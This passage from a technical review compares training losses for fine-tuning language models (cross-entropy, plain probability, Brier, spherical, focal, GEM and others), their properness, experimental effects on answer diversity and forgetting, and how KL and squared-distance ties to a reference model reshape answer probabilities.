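Li, Qiu and colleagues study a family of losses that connects cross-entropy to plain probability:

(1 − p_y^a) / a.

The loss (1 − p_y^a)/a approaches −log p_y as a approaches 0. At a = 1 it is 1 − p_y, which has the same gradient as the plain probability loss, −p_y. The pull on the target token's logit is p_y^a(1 − p_y). Wang and colleagues describe the two factors as a gate and an error. The gate, p_y^a, determines how much of the error reaches the logits, and the error, 1 − p_y, measures how wrong the model is. The pull is strongest at p_y = a/(a + 1), which is 0 for cross-entropy, 0.5 for a = 1 and about 0.91 for a = 10.

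Li, Qiu and colleagues call a loss *prior-leaning* if most of its gradient weight falls on tokens to which the model already gives a fairly high probability, and *prior-averse* if most of it falls on unlikely tokens. "Prior" here means the predictions the model brings from pretraining. The boundary between the two is a matter of choice, but the shape of the loss gives some guidance. The gradient weight peaks at a p_y of 0.5 or below if the loss is a convex function of p_y, as −log p_y is, and at 0.5 or above if it is concave.

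Focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, was designed to concentrate training on hard examples, and it is more prior-averse than cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the gradient on the target token's logit has magnitude 1.10 when the target has probability 0.1, compared with 0.90 for cross-entropy. When the target has probability 0.9, the magnitude is only 0.003, compared with 0.10 for cross-entropy.

Prior-leaning losses rely on the base model being mostly right, so they should suit subjects that pretraining covered well. Li, Qiu and colleagues' experimental results, described in the next section, are broadly consistent with this.

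*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to derive the same gradient as the plain-probability loss. It rewrites supervised fine-tuning as if the model sampled its own answers and received a reward whenever it produced the example. To reproduce the cross-entropy gradient, the reward has to be one divided by the answer's probability, so an answer with probability 0.01 gets a reward of 100. The paper's method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss by the model's current probability and treats that multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, which makes the reward 1 for every example. In practice, the method applies the multiplier to each token separately because the probability of a whole answer is numerically unstable.

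*PriFT* (2026) lists several successors. Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting gives unlikely tokens less weight but keeps that weight from vanishing. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning bases the weight on the whole prediction instead of the target alone, and reduces it where the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. The model therefore still learns an unlikely target at full strength if it was unsure.

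All these methods multiply the cross-entropy gradient by a weight that is zero or positive. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, prove that such a weight can only raise the target's logit and lower that of every other token, or leave all the logits unchanged. The weight therefore affects only how strongly the model imitates an example. The Brier gradient is not the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by such a weight, as the two middle tokens showed.

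### What a loss gives up by being improper

Every loss in the family with a above 0 is improper. Suppose the true distribution is q. Minimizing the expected loss then means maximizing Σⱼ qⱼ pⱼ^a. For a between 0 and 1, setting the slopes equal gives an optimum with

pⱼ proportional to qⱼ^(1/(1−a)).

The exponent is 1 only when a = 0. When a is between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1, so the best prediction exaggerates whatever is common. When a is 1 or more, the best prediction puts all its probability on the most common answer, which is why the weather forecaster gained by claiming to be certain of sun.

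For smaller a the exaggeration is milder. With beliefs of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), she would do best to state about (0.73, 0.18, 0.08) at a = 0.1 and (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) at a = 0.5. For a below 1, the distortion is the same as from lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more predictable, except that training builds it into the model. A behaviour found in 1% of the fine-tuning answers would end up at 0.01% with a = 0.5, and at zero with a = 1.

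Wang and colleagues link this family to a generalized form of entropy. Their proof assumes that the expected loss is lowest when the model outputs the true distribution, which is false for every a above 0.

Focal loss, by contrast, makes rare behaviours more common than they are in the data. With γ = 2 and two possible outcomes, the prediction that minimises the loss for an event that happens 90% of the time is only about 70%.

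Fine-tuning data seldom contain exactly the same context twice, which qualifies the claim that plain probability collapses onto the most common answer. If each context has only one answer, plain probability and the Brier score have the same optimum, which is certainty about that answer. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) explains that the two conflict on problems the model cannot distinguish. Suppose 70% of such problems have answer A and 30% have answer B because of a detail the model doesn't detect. Plain probability drives the model to answer A every time. With a proper loss, the model keeps producing B 30% of the time, so B is still available if the model later learns to detect the detail.

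Fan writes about reinforcement learning on final answers, but the algebra is the same for tokens. The probability of the target splits exactly into two parts:

p_y = ½(2p_y − N²) + ½N².

The first part is half the Brier score, and the second is half of N², the chance that two independent draws from the model agree. N² grows as the model becomes more concentrated, whether or not the model is right. The Brier loss is therefore twice the plain-probability loss plus N². The added N² makes the loss proper again by removing the reward for concentration. It also raised the middle tokens in the four-token example.

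The term subtracted from p_y must be ½N², up to a constant, for the expected score to be highest at the true proportions q. Suppose the subtracted term is some function X(p) that doesn't depend on the target. The expected score is then Σⱼ qⱼpⱼ − X(p), and at its maximum qⱼ − ∂X/∂pⱼ must be the same for all tokens. For the maximum to be at p = q for every q, ∂X/∂pⱼ must equal pⱼ plus a constant, so X must be ½N² plus a constant. Fan gives an example with true proportions (0.625, 0.125, 0.25). Subtracting ¼N² gives an optimum of (0.875, 0, 0.125), which is too concentrated, and subtracting N² gives about (0.48, 0.23, 0.29), which is too flat.

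Fan also proves a general version. Any smooth score that depends only on the target's probability, and rises with it, splits into a strictly proper score and a part that ignores the target. With three or more possible answers, that second part is constant only for the log score. So each member of Li, Qiu and colleagues' family has a proper partner. It is the score

(a + 1)p_y^a − a Σⱼ pⱼ^(a+1),

which belongs to a family of power scores that Shao and colleagues attribute to Selten. At a = 1 it is the Brier score. A developer who wants to give unlikely targets less weight does not have to accept an improper loss to get it.

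### Each loss as imitation of a different target

The gradients have another reading, which Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, propose. If a model trains with cross-entropy towards a distribution Q instead of a single token, the gradient on logit j is pⱼ − Qⱼ. Turning this around, any loss with gradient gⱼ gives the model, at that moment, the same push as cross-entropy towards

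Qⱼ = pⱼ − gⱼ.

For ordinary cross-entropy, Q puts everything on the example's token. For plain probability, it puts 2p_y − p_y² on the target and (1 − p_y)pⱼ on each other token. In the four-token example, the implied targets are:

- (0, 0, 0, 1) for cross-entropy
- (0.46, 0.33, 0.17, 0.04) for Brier
- (0.688, 0.199, 0.090, 0.024) for spherical
- (0.693, 0.198, 0.089, 0.020) for plain probability

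The model predicts (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01). The spherical and plain-probability losses in effect train it towards that prediction with a slight correction, and the Brier loss trains it towards a flattened version. Of the four losses, only cross-entropy has a target that doesn't depend on the model's existing prediction.

Xie and colleagues use this reading to sort variants of fine-tuning by how much probability they assign to the example's token and how they distribute the remaining probability. Weighted losses like Dynamic Fine-Tuning distribute the remainder according to the model's current predictions. Label smoothing spreads it evenly over the vocabulary, and a KL penalty of the right form distributes it according to the reference model's predictions. Xie and colleagues object to using the current predictions because an example token with very low probability then gets almost no support,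 even if it is what the developers want to teach. Their own method bases part of the remainder on the predictions of a teacher model that has already been instruction-tuned.

They consider the implied target more fundamental than the loss, but the target changes whenever the model does and also depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling cross-entropy doesn't change its optimum, but the implied target then puts more than 1 on the example's token and negative amounts on the rest. The spherical loss can produce negative amounts even without rescaling, for instance when two tokens have probability 0.3 each and thousands of others share the remainder. The implied target describes the direction and strength of the next step, but where training would end if it continued still depends on whether the loss is proper.

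## What have experiments with other losses in supervised fine-tuning found?

A loss that has a small gradient on unlikely tokens should leave more of the base model's behaviour in place. A good test would change only the loss, then compare each fine-tuned model with the untuned one. Several experiments do change only the loss, but they mostly report task scores, such as translation quality or the share of maths problems solved. These scores measure how useful a model is, but they provide much less information about which of the base model's other answers have become rare or disappeared.

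### Brier and spherical losses

In 2024, Shao and colleagues trained text-generating models with scoring rules other than the log score, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. They first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch. Models trained with the log score improved fastest and ended with the highest quality, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. They suggest this is because the log score has larger gradients early in training, and because settings such as the learning rate came from earlier work that had used the log score.

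The order reversed when training started from a model that had already learned with the log score. Shao and colleagues took a saved copy from partway through a run and finished training with a different loss, keeping the total number of training steps the same for every model. They measured English-to-German translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The score rose from 27.6 to 28.0 with the Brier loss and to 28.1 with the spherical loss.

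The gains were larger for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two base models from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned both on 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4 and varied only the loss. ROUGE, in the last row, measures overlap with a human summary.

| Model and task | Cross-entropy | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, English to German (BLEU) | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| LLaMA-7B, average of four translation directions | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
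| LLaMA-13B, English to German | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |
| LLaMA-13B, average of four translation directions | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, summarisation (average of three ROUGE scores) | 22.5 | 25.5 | 24.4 |

Summarisation scores rose by about three points with the Brier loss and about two with the spherical loss. These figures follow the paper's table; its text attributes the three-point gain to the spherical loss. The advantage in translation was about half as large for the 13B model as for the 7B model.

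Both losses are strictly proper, so this is a clean comparison of proper rules. But the LLaMA results are task scores, with no measurements of the untuned models. The translations and summaries also came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of drawing tokens at random, so the scores depend mostly on each model's top choices. The losses could have changed the rarer answers substantially without affecting BLEU or ROUGE.

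Results on MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, were more mixed. The Brier and spherical models did better overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information, while the cross-entropy model did better at writing, roleplay, and science and technology questions. The experiment didn't test whether cross-entropy had kept more of the base model's range. That could explain the writing and roleplay results, since those tasks allow many good answers, but it doesn't fit the science and technology result.

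Better evidence about rare answers comes from the small translation model. When it was trained with the Brier or spherical loss, its Brier and spherical scores improved but its log score fell sharply. The model must therefore have become more accurate on typical tokens while giving far lower probability to some tokens in the human translations. Those tokens were unusual but acceptable choices, and the Brier and spherical losses hardly penalise the drop in their probability.

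An experiment with label smoothing supports the same conclusion. Shao and colleagues trained models on ten small translation datasets with smoothed targets, which give every token in the vocabulary a little probability. Further training with an ordinary Brier loss lowered average BLEU from 33.91 to 33.63, and a smoothed version of the loss recovered only part of the drop, reaching 33.80. Adding a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability had fallen below the smoothing level raised BLEU to 34.49. The spherical loss showed the same pattern. In these models, the Brier and spherical losses were too flat to maintain small probabilities without the logarithmic penalty.

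### Plain probability and what the base model already knows

Li, Qiu and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments, on eight models and 27 benchmarks, but with improper losses. They mainly compared cross-entropy with the plain-probability loss. For each model and dataset, they trained with both losses on the same examples, at the same learning rate, for a single pass through the data.

The researchers chose subjects that pretraining had covered to different degrees, and checked this by measuring the probability the untuned models gave to the tokens in the training answers. The average probability was about 0.8 for maths solutions, just over 0.5 for medical reasoning, and close to zero for puzzles in which the model has to read a word drawn in text characters.

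| Subject | Model | Untuned | Cross-entropy | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of five tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, average of ten tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles, exact answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Plain probability did much better in maths, the two losses tied in medicine, and the model learned the puzzles only with cross-entropy. Results for the other models were mostly similar, although none of them scored above 1.4% on the puzzles with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also did better in seven languages that are scarce in pretraining data, including Telugu and Yoruba, by 16.2 to 13.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

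These results suggest that fine-tuning serves different purposes in different subjects. A model that already predicts most of a maths solution mainly needs to learn to use what it knows, and forcing it to copy every surprising token can interfere with that. Two further tests support this interpretation. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, cross-entropy that skipped tokens with a probability below 0.2 scored 38.16, even better than plain probability. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training on only the 10% of tokens that the untuned model had predicted most confidently beat ordinary cross-entropy on all tokens, even though those 10% contain almost no information that is new to the model.

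On the puzzles, training with plain probability failed to teach the model anything and also made it worse than the base model. Qwen2.5-7B's score for how closely its answers resembled the right ones fell from 44.92 before fine-tuning to 10.15 after it. One possible reason is that plain probability drives a model towards the most common token on puzzles it cannot tell apart, which may produce answers that resemble none of the right ones.

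Part of the 14-point gap in maths may come from a sharper distribution rather than from better preserved knowledge. Li, Qiu and colleagues sampled the maths answers at temperature 1, which draws directly from the model's distribution. For medicine and puzzles they used temperature 0, which always takes the most likely token. At temperature 1, the model has many chances to draw an unlikely token and go wrong in a solution of several hundred tokens. Training with plain probability reduces that risk by concentrating the distribution, but so does lowering the temperature of a model trained with cross-entropy.

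Li, Qiu and colleagues also compared the losses on general instructions, using an automatic judge to choose between the two models' answers. The judge chose the plain-probability model's answer 41% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter base model, 50% with a 7-billion one and 57% with a 14-billion one. They attribute the trend to stronger base models. However, they also used a learning rate fifty times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, so the trend may not be due to the base models alone.

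The largest difference between the losses appeared when some training labels were wrong. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B answered 82% of the questions in a multiple-choice science test correctly. Fine-tuning on clean labels raised this to 95.0% with cross-entropy and 93.4% with plain probability. With what the paper calls small amounts of label noise, plain probability still reached 91.6%, but cross-entropy fell to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A few random errors would not change which answer is most likely at the optimum of cross-entropy, so the drop needs another explanation, such as unstable training or errors that were not random.

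Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparison and got nearly the same maths scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 23.46 with cross-entropy and 35.84 with plain probability. The medical scores were again close. But Qwen2.5-7B trained with cross-entropy solved only 0.78% of the puzzles, against 35.20% in the original experiment. Its answers were still closer to the right ones than those of the plain-probability model, so cross-entropy still did better by that measure, but the size of its advantage seems to depend heavily on details of the training.

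That paper also tested Dynamic Entropy Fine-Tuning (DEFT), a loss that adapts to the model's confidence. DEFT belongs to the family (1 − p_y^a)/a and sets the value of a separately at each position to N², the concentration of the model's prediction. It behaves like cross-entropy where the model is unsure and like plain probability where the model is confident. Like the other members of the family with a above 0, it is improper. After training on the same mixture of general and maths data, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 34.8 on general tests and 9.7 on maths with cross-entropy, 33.4 and 13.1 with plain probability, and 36.0 and 12.1 with DEFT. The better of the two fixed losses was cross-entropy on general tests but plain probability on maths.

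### Long reasoning traces

Recent models often learn to reason by imitating long worked solutions from a stronger model. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, compared cross-entropy with plain probability on solutions of three lengths. They used the same settings for both losses and did not tune them separately. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five maths benchmarks, which was 19.1% before fine-tuning.

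| Training solutions | Average length in tokens | Cross-entropy | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 426 | 22.8 | 37.4 |
| Medium | 1,337 | 42.8 | 44.1 |
| Long | 9,062 | 45.6 | 40.5 |

Plain probability had a large advantage on short solutions, which matches the earlier maths results, but it did worse on long ones. This reversal appeared in all four models compared. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the gradients. Long solutions contain many points where the writer doubts a step or tries something else, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively". These tokens are hard to predict, so plain probability gives them small gradients and the model barely learns them.

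As further evidence, the paper cites two models that it describes as rambling after plain-probability training on long solutions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 29,000 tokens per answer, against 14,000 with cross-entropy, as if it had not learned when to stop. But Qwen3-4B-Base wrote only half as much as it did with cross-entropy. The two models failed in different ways, though both failures could result from not learning the long style.

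The datasets also differed in more than length. The short solutions came from a public collection, and the models trained on them for one pass. The medium and long ones came from Qwen3-4B, and training on them took three passes by default. Still, all three datasets covered maths, which these models knew well from pretraining, so which loss works better must depend not only on knowledge of the subject but also on whether the base model already tends to write in the style of the training answers.

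Whether those answers are correct seems to matter less. Averaged over both losses, models trained only on solutions with wrong final answers were 97.7% as accurate as models trained on correct ones. Many of the wrong solutions were well organised and contained only a small mistake. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to arrange knowledge it already has.

The same experiments contain some of the clearest evidence that plain probability makes alternative answers rarer. For the medium-length solutions, the researchers measured pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 16 samples. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 62.8% before fine-tuning, 69.6% after cross-entropy and 62.5% after plain probability. Yet the plain-probability model's single answers were slightly more accurate on average. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar gap, 68.1% against 61.0%,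 but the difference was only about one point for the other two models.

On two of the four models, the plain probability loss made the usual solution more reliable, but less usual solutions that were sometimes right showed up less often in the samples. The theory predicts this for an improper loss that favours the most common answer. Sixteen draws are too few to show whether the missing solutions are gone or just rarer, because an answer that appears once in a hundred draws would usually be absent from both counts.

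### Losses designed to keep answers varied

A separate line of work, which began in 2024 with GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), tries to stop fine-tuning from narrowing a model's answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present GEM as a replacement for cross-entropy in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They object that cross-entropy lowers the probability of every token except the target, including sensible alternatives. Training on "I like coffee", for example, makes "tea" less likely.

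Cross-entropy lowers the logit of each other token in proportion to its probability pⱼ. GEM instead uses a sharpened copy of the model's prediction,

rⱼ proportional to pⱼ^(1/β),

where β is between 0 and 1, and 0.7 in the main experiments. Sharpening moves most of the downward push onto the model's top choices. Take the earlier prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01) with the last token as the target. GEM lowers the first three logits by about 0.82, 0.14 and 0.04, instead of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09. If the first token is the target and the last one begins an insult, GEM lowers the insult's logit by only 0.002, about a fifth as much as cross-entropy. The protection for rare alternatives applies to unwanted ones as well.

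GEM is not a proper scoring rule, because its optimum is flatter than the data. If the data have the distribution q, the optimum is proportional to qⱼ^β. With β = 0.7, a behaviour found in 0.1% of the training answers would have an optimal probability of about 0.8%. A behaviour absent from the data still has an optimal probability of zero, so GEM keeps it only because training stops early.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM has the same gradient as β times the cross-entropy of the sharpened distribution r. GEM therefore trains the model to give the right probabilities when sampled at temperature β, and users then sample it at temperature 1. At the optimum, this is equivalent to training with ordinary cross-entropy and raising the temperature afterwards. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that the two methods give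 different models because real fine-tuning stops before the optimum.

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same data with each loss. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are, was 0.42 after cross-entropy and 0.76 after GEM. With one attempt per programming problem, the cross-entropy model solved 32.7% and the GEM model 32.6%. With 100 attempts per problem, they solved 75.5% and 82.5% at least once. The extra variety therefore included correct solutions that the cross-entropy model rarely or never produced.

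Klypa and Cherednichenko compare more directly with base behaviour, because they also measured the untuned models. They drew several answers to each prompt and computed how much the answers overlapped, from 0 to 100, where lower means more varied. Another language model rated quality from 0 to 5. The table shows the results for OLMo-2-13B.

| Loss | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
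|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Cross-entropy doubled the overlap on stories and tripled it on short instructions. Focal loss, GEM and TOFU reduced this narrowing but gave slightly lower quality, while λ-PR's quality fell below that of the untuned model. Klypa and Cherednichenko designed TOFU, which multiplies the GEM gradient by the weight from focal loss. λ-PR, an earlier method, leaves out tokens that the model already predicts well. None of these alternatives is strictly proper. The other models showed a similar pattern, except that Qwen-3-8B's stories were already repetitive before this fine-tuning, probably because its developers had trained it beyond pretraining.

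Klypa and Cherednichenko blame the narrowing on the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining and neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. They take focal loss's success as support for the second explanation, since focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model predicts badly. But the distribution that minimizes focal loss is also flatter than the data distribution, so focal loss would produce more varied answers even if neglect of rare patterns did not contribute to the narrowing.

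Variety is also an imperfect measure of what a model keeps of its base behaviour. λ-PR made answers far more varied than the untuned model's, but also much worse. TOFU's stories overlapped with one another about as much as the base model's did, but they could still be quite different from the base model's stories. Showing that a loss preserves base behaviour would require checking whether particular kinds of answer appear as often as they did before fine-tuning.

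In maths, the added variety helped with repeated attempts and sometimes hurt single ones. On the GSM8K benchmark, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 81.7% of problems at least once after cross-entropy and 88.0% after TOFU, but the average success rate of a single answer was lower after TOFU, at 46.8% compared with 60.1%. The plain probability loss had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B-Base, with slightly better single answers but fewer problems solved at least once.

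### Scoring whole texts

Token-level losses train a model on text that someone else wrote, so they never test how it continues from its own output. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, use a loss that compares the model's own completions with reference completions. A frozen copy of the pretrained model turns each text y into a vector of features φ(y), taken from its internal activations. For each prompt, the loss is the squared distance between two averages:

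‖ E[φ(model's completion)] − E[φ(reference completion)] ‖².

The loss is strictly proper if any two different distributions of texts have different average features. In the extreme case where φ gives every possible text its own coordinate, the averages are the two probability distributions, and the loss is the squared distance between them, which is the Brier divergence for whole texts. Sampling avoids the impossible sum over all texts, and coarser features let similar texts count as similar.

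The training procedure has the model write several short completions, each eight tokens long in the experiments. It rewards each completion for resembling the reference and penalises it for resembling the model's other completions. Like N² in the Brier score, this penalty keeps the model from settling on one answer.

Jelassi and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On programming problems, it did better than supervised fine-tuning and at least matched reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. It also gave lower cross-entropy on held-out code than supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning raised cross-entropy above the untuned model's.

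Energy-based fine-tuning trains on the model's own samples, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm and adds a cross-entropy term to the objective. Any of these could account for part of the improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. It includes the untuned model, but mainly on code benchmarks and overall fit to the data, not on the rates of particular behaviours.

### Forgetting

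Studies of forgetting usually measure skills that developers want to keep, by testing a fine-tuned model on subjects outside its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues did this for GEM with six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Cross-entropy lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average by 1.5 points and GEM lowered it by 0.3. Both runs used the same data and training settings, so the difference comes from the loss. But GEM also left the model's parameters closer to their starting values. Cross-entropy with a lower learning rate might have done the same, in which case the smaller drop would depend on how far the parameters moved rather than on which tokens the loss protected.

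Klypa and Cherednichenko found no such benefit. Models trained with cross-entropy, focal loss, GEM and TOFU scored about the same on two benchmarks of factual knowledge, though some gave much more varied answers to open-ended prompts than others. Only λ-PR did consistently worse. In these experiments, a model could lose much of the variety in its answers without losing factual knowledge. However, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and froze the original ones, which may have limited forgetting under every loss.

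Some forgetting also occurs in the subject the model is trained on. In the maths experiments of Li, Qiu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 6.0% of the AIME 2024 competition problems before fine-tuning. After training on worked solutions, its score fell to 2.7% with cross-entropy and rose to 8.8% with plain probability. On AMC, another competition, cross-entropy lowered the score from 24.7% to 22.5% and plain probability raised it to 41.1%. Cross-entropy apparently damaged an ability the base model already had. However, the tests are small, and the earlier caution about temperature applies, because a flatter distribution would also lower the scores.

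After training on Python, supervised fine-tuning left the model worse than its base version at other programming languages, while energy-based fine-tuning, the method of Jelassi and colleagues, left it better. Again, this doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because energy-based fine-tuning trains the model on its own samples, which may itself limit changes outside the task.

Wang and colleagues varied only the loss when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on maths and then tested it on ten medical benchmarks. The average score was 43.1 with cross-entropy, 44.1 with plain probability and 45.4 with DEFT. Plain probability scored higher than cross-entropy on five of the benchmarks and lower on the other five, so its one-point lead is weak evidence that it causes less forgetting.

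The untuned model averaged only 22.8 on the same medical benchmarks, and maths training nearly doubled its scores under every loss, presumably because the model learned to work through a question and state an answer clearly. The paper presents the comparison as a stress test for catastrophic forgetting, but a gain that large could hide considerable forgetting of medical knowledge. The loss functions may also differ in how well they teach the answer format, not only in how much knowledge they preserve.

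## When a model is tied to its base, which answers vanish and which are only made rarer?

If reward were all that counted in preference tuning, the best model would give only the highest-scoring answers, whatever else it used to say. Developers therefore add a *tie*, a penalty for distance from the reference model. Write π(y) for the trained model's probability of giving the whole answer y to some prompt, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability and r(y) for the reward. The usual aim is to maximise

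Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. D is almost always the KL divergence, but any Bregman divergence or f-divergence could take its place.

The reference model is the model as it was at the start of the training stage, so a tie to it can preserve a base-model behaviour only if earlier stages left that behaviour in place. The examples below use the base model itself as the reference.

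### Three ties from three scoring rules

Suppose D is the Bregman divergence of a convex function G, and write g(y, π) for the slope of G as the probability of y rises. At the best π, no small transfer of probability between two answers can raise the objective. A little more probability on y gains r(y) − β[g(y, π) − g(y, π₀)], so this quantity must be equal for all answers that keep some probability. Rearranging gives

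g(y, π) = g(y, π₀) + r(y)/β − c,

where c is the same for every answer. The tie therefore adds the reward to the slope, and the result depends on what the slope is.

For KL, the slope is the logarithm of π(y) plus a constant. Adding to a logarithm means multiplying the probability, so

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

For half the squared distance, ½ Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))², the slope is π(y) itself. The reward then adds directly to the probability, with a cut-off because probabilities cannot be negative:

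π(y) = max(π₀(y) + r(y)/β − c, 0).

The Brier divergence is twice this, which only changes the scale of β. For the spherical divergence, the slope is π(y)/‖π‖, so the same thing happens to the probability vector after scaling it to length one:

π(y)/‖π‖ = max(π₀(y)/‖π₀‖ + r(y)/β − c, 0).

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one or, in the spherical case, gives the scaled vector a length of one.

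*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL optimum assigns positive probability to every answer the reference model could give. The other two ties can set an answer's probability to exactly zero.

### Four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward is 0 for the first two and −1 for the others. For a fair comparison, β is set separately for each of the three ties in the table, so that each leaves a total of 2.7% of the probability on the two penalised answers.

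| Answer | Base | Reward | KL (β = 0.715) | Half squared distance (β = 10) | Spherical (β ≈ 9.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.649 | 0.637 | 0.647 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.324 | 0.337 | 0.326 |
| C | 0.09 | −1 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| D | 0.01 | −1 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The KL tie multiplies the probabilities of C and D by exp(−1/0.715), which is 0.247, and then rescales all four probabilities. C remains nine times as likely as D, as it was before training. The squared-distance tie subtracts 0.1 from both, which takes C to −0.01 and D to −0.09. Adding 0.037 to every answer brings the total back to one and raises C to 0.027, but D is still below zero, so its probability becomes zero.

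With the squared-distance tie, D reaches zero once β falls to 50, when training has had little effect on C, which still has a probability of 0.08. C lasts until β is about 7.1. The two answers are equally bad, but C survives longer because the base model gave it more often. Under KL, the two become rarer together.

The two ties also affect good answers differently. KL keeps A twice as likely as B, while squared distance keeps A's probability 0.30 above B's. A rare good answer therefore stays rare under KL. *SAGE* (2026) makes the related argument that KL ties in training for reasoning sharpen the reference model's common approaches and suppress its rare ones. Under a squared-distance tie, a rare good answer receives the same addition as a common one, which can multiply its probability many times.

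The power scores from the discussion of improper losses connect the log score (a near 0) to the Brier score (a = 1). A tie based on any power score with a above 0 can delete answers, giving them zero probability. When ties with a = 0.5 and a = 0.1 each leave 2.7% on C and D together, the first deletes D and the second leaves it about 0.2%. da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, trace such zeros to a generalised exponential function, which can reach zero, whereas the ordinary exponential only approaches it.

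Some researchers want terrible actions to have zero probability. In *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yang and Zhang (2019) studied general decision problems, with a bonus for spreading probability over actions instead of a tie to a trained model. They object that the usual entropy bonus, which corresponds to KL, leaves some probability on terrible actions and may make a policy unsafe. But a policy with only one action has no alternative when, for example, a car's planned route is congested.

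The best policy provably keeps every action if the slope of the bonus is infinite at zero probability. If the slope is finite, the policy drops every action whose value is below a threshold, and the bonus's coefficient controls how many it keeps. The policy keeps only the best action as the coefficient falls towards zero, and approaches equal probabilities for all actions as the coefficient grows.

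### The cost of moving to answers the base model never gives

Tying a language model to its base by squared distance has a serious drawback, because the penalty does not depend on how likely the base was to give each answer. Moving 5% of the probability from A to B adds a penalty of 0.0025, and so does moving it to an answer with a base probability of one in a million. Under KL, the penalties are 0.006 and 0.49, so the second is about 80 times as large.

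Rewards have mistakes, and nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones. If we add to the example a thousand nonsense answers that the base model would practically never give and that the reward fails to penalise, and keep the same settings of β, the squared-distance tie deletes both C and D and gives nearly all of their 10% to the nonsense. The spherical tie gives the nonsense about 68% of the total probability. The KL tie leaves the nonsense as improbable as before, because it multiplies the tiny base probability of each nonsense answer by only a moderate factor.

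Tying a model to its base by squared distance restrains it less as the number of possible texts grows. If two models each spread their probability evenly over a million texts and have none in common, half the squared distance between them is only one in a million, so a tie on whole answers would have almost no effect. Applying it to one token at a time would help, since the vocabulary is much smaller, but it would still barely penalise the loss of tokens the base model would almost never choose.

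Philosophers have had a version of this argument about how people should revise their beliefs after uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light. The evidence corresponds to the reward in fine-tuning. The traditional answer, Jeffrey's rule, multiplies the probability of every possibility in a group by the same number. In *Consequences of Minimizing Inaccuracy*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) show that minimising expected inaccuracy under the Brier score instead requires adding the same number to each probability in the group and setting any negative result to zero.

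In *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, Levinstein objects to the additive rule with an example about a car behind a door. You are 95% sure that the car is blue, and you give ghosts a probability of 0.05%, whatever the car's colour. The door opens, and in fairly good light you become 99% sure that the car is red. Jeffrey's rule leaves your opinion about ghosts unchanged, but the additive rule makes you 47% sure that they exist, because it adds as much probability to "red car and ghosts" as to "red car and no ghosts".

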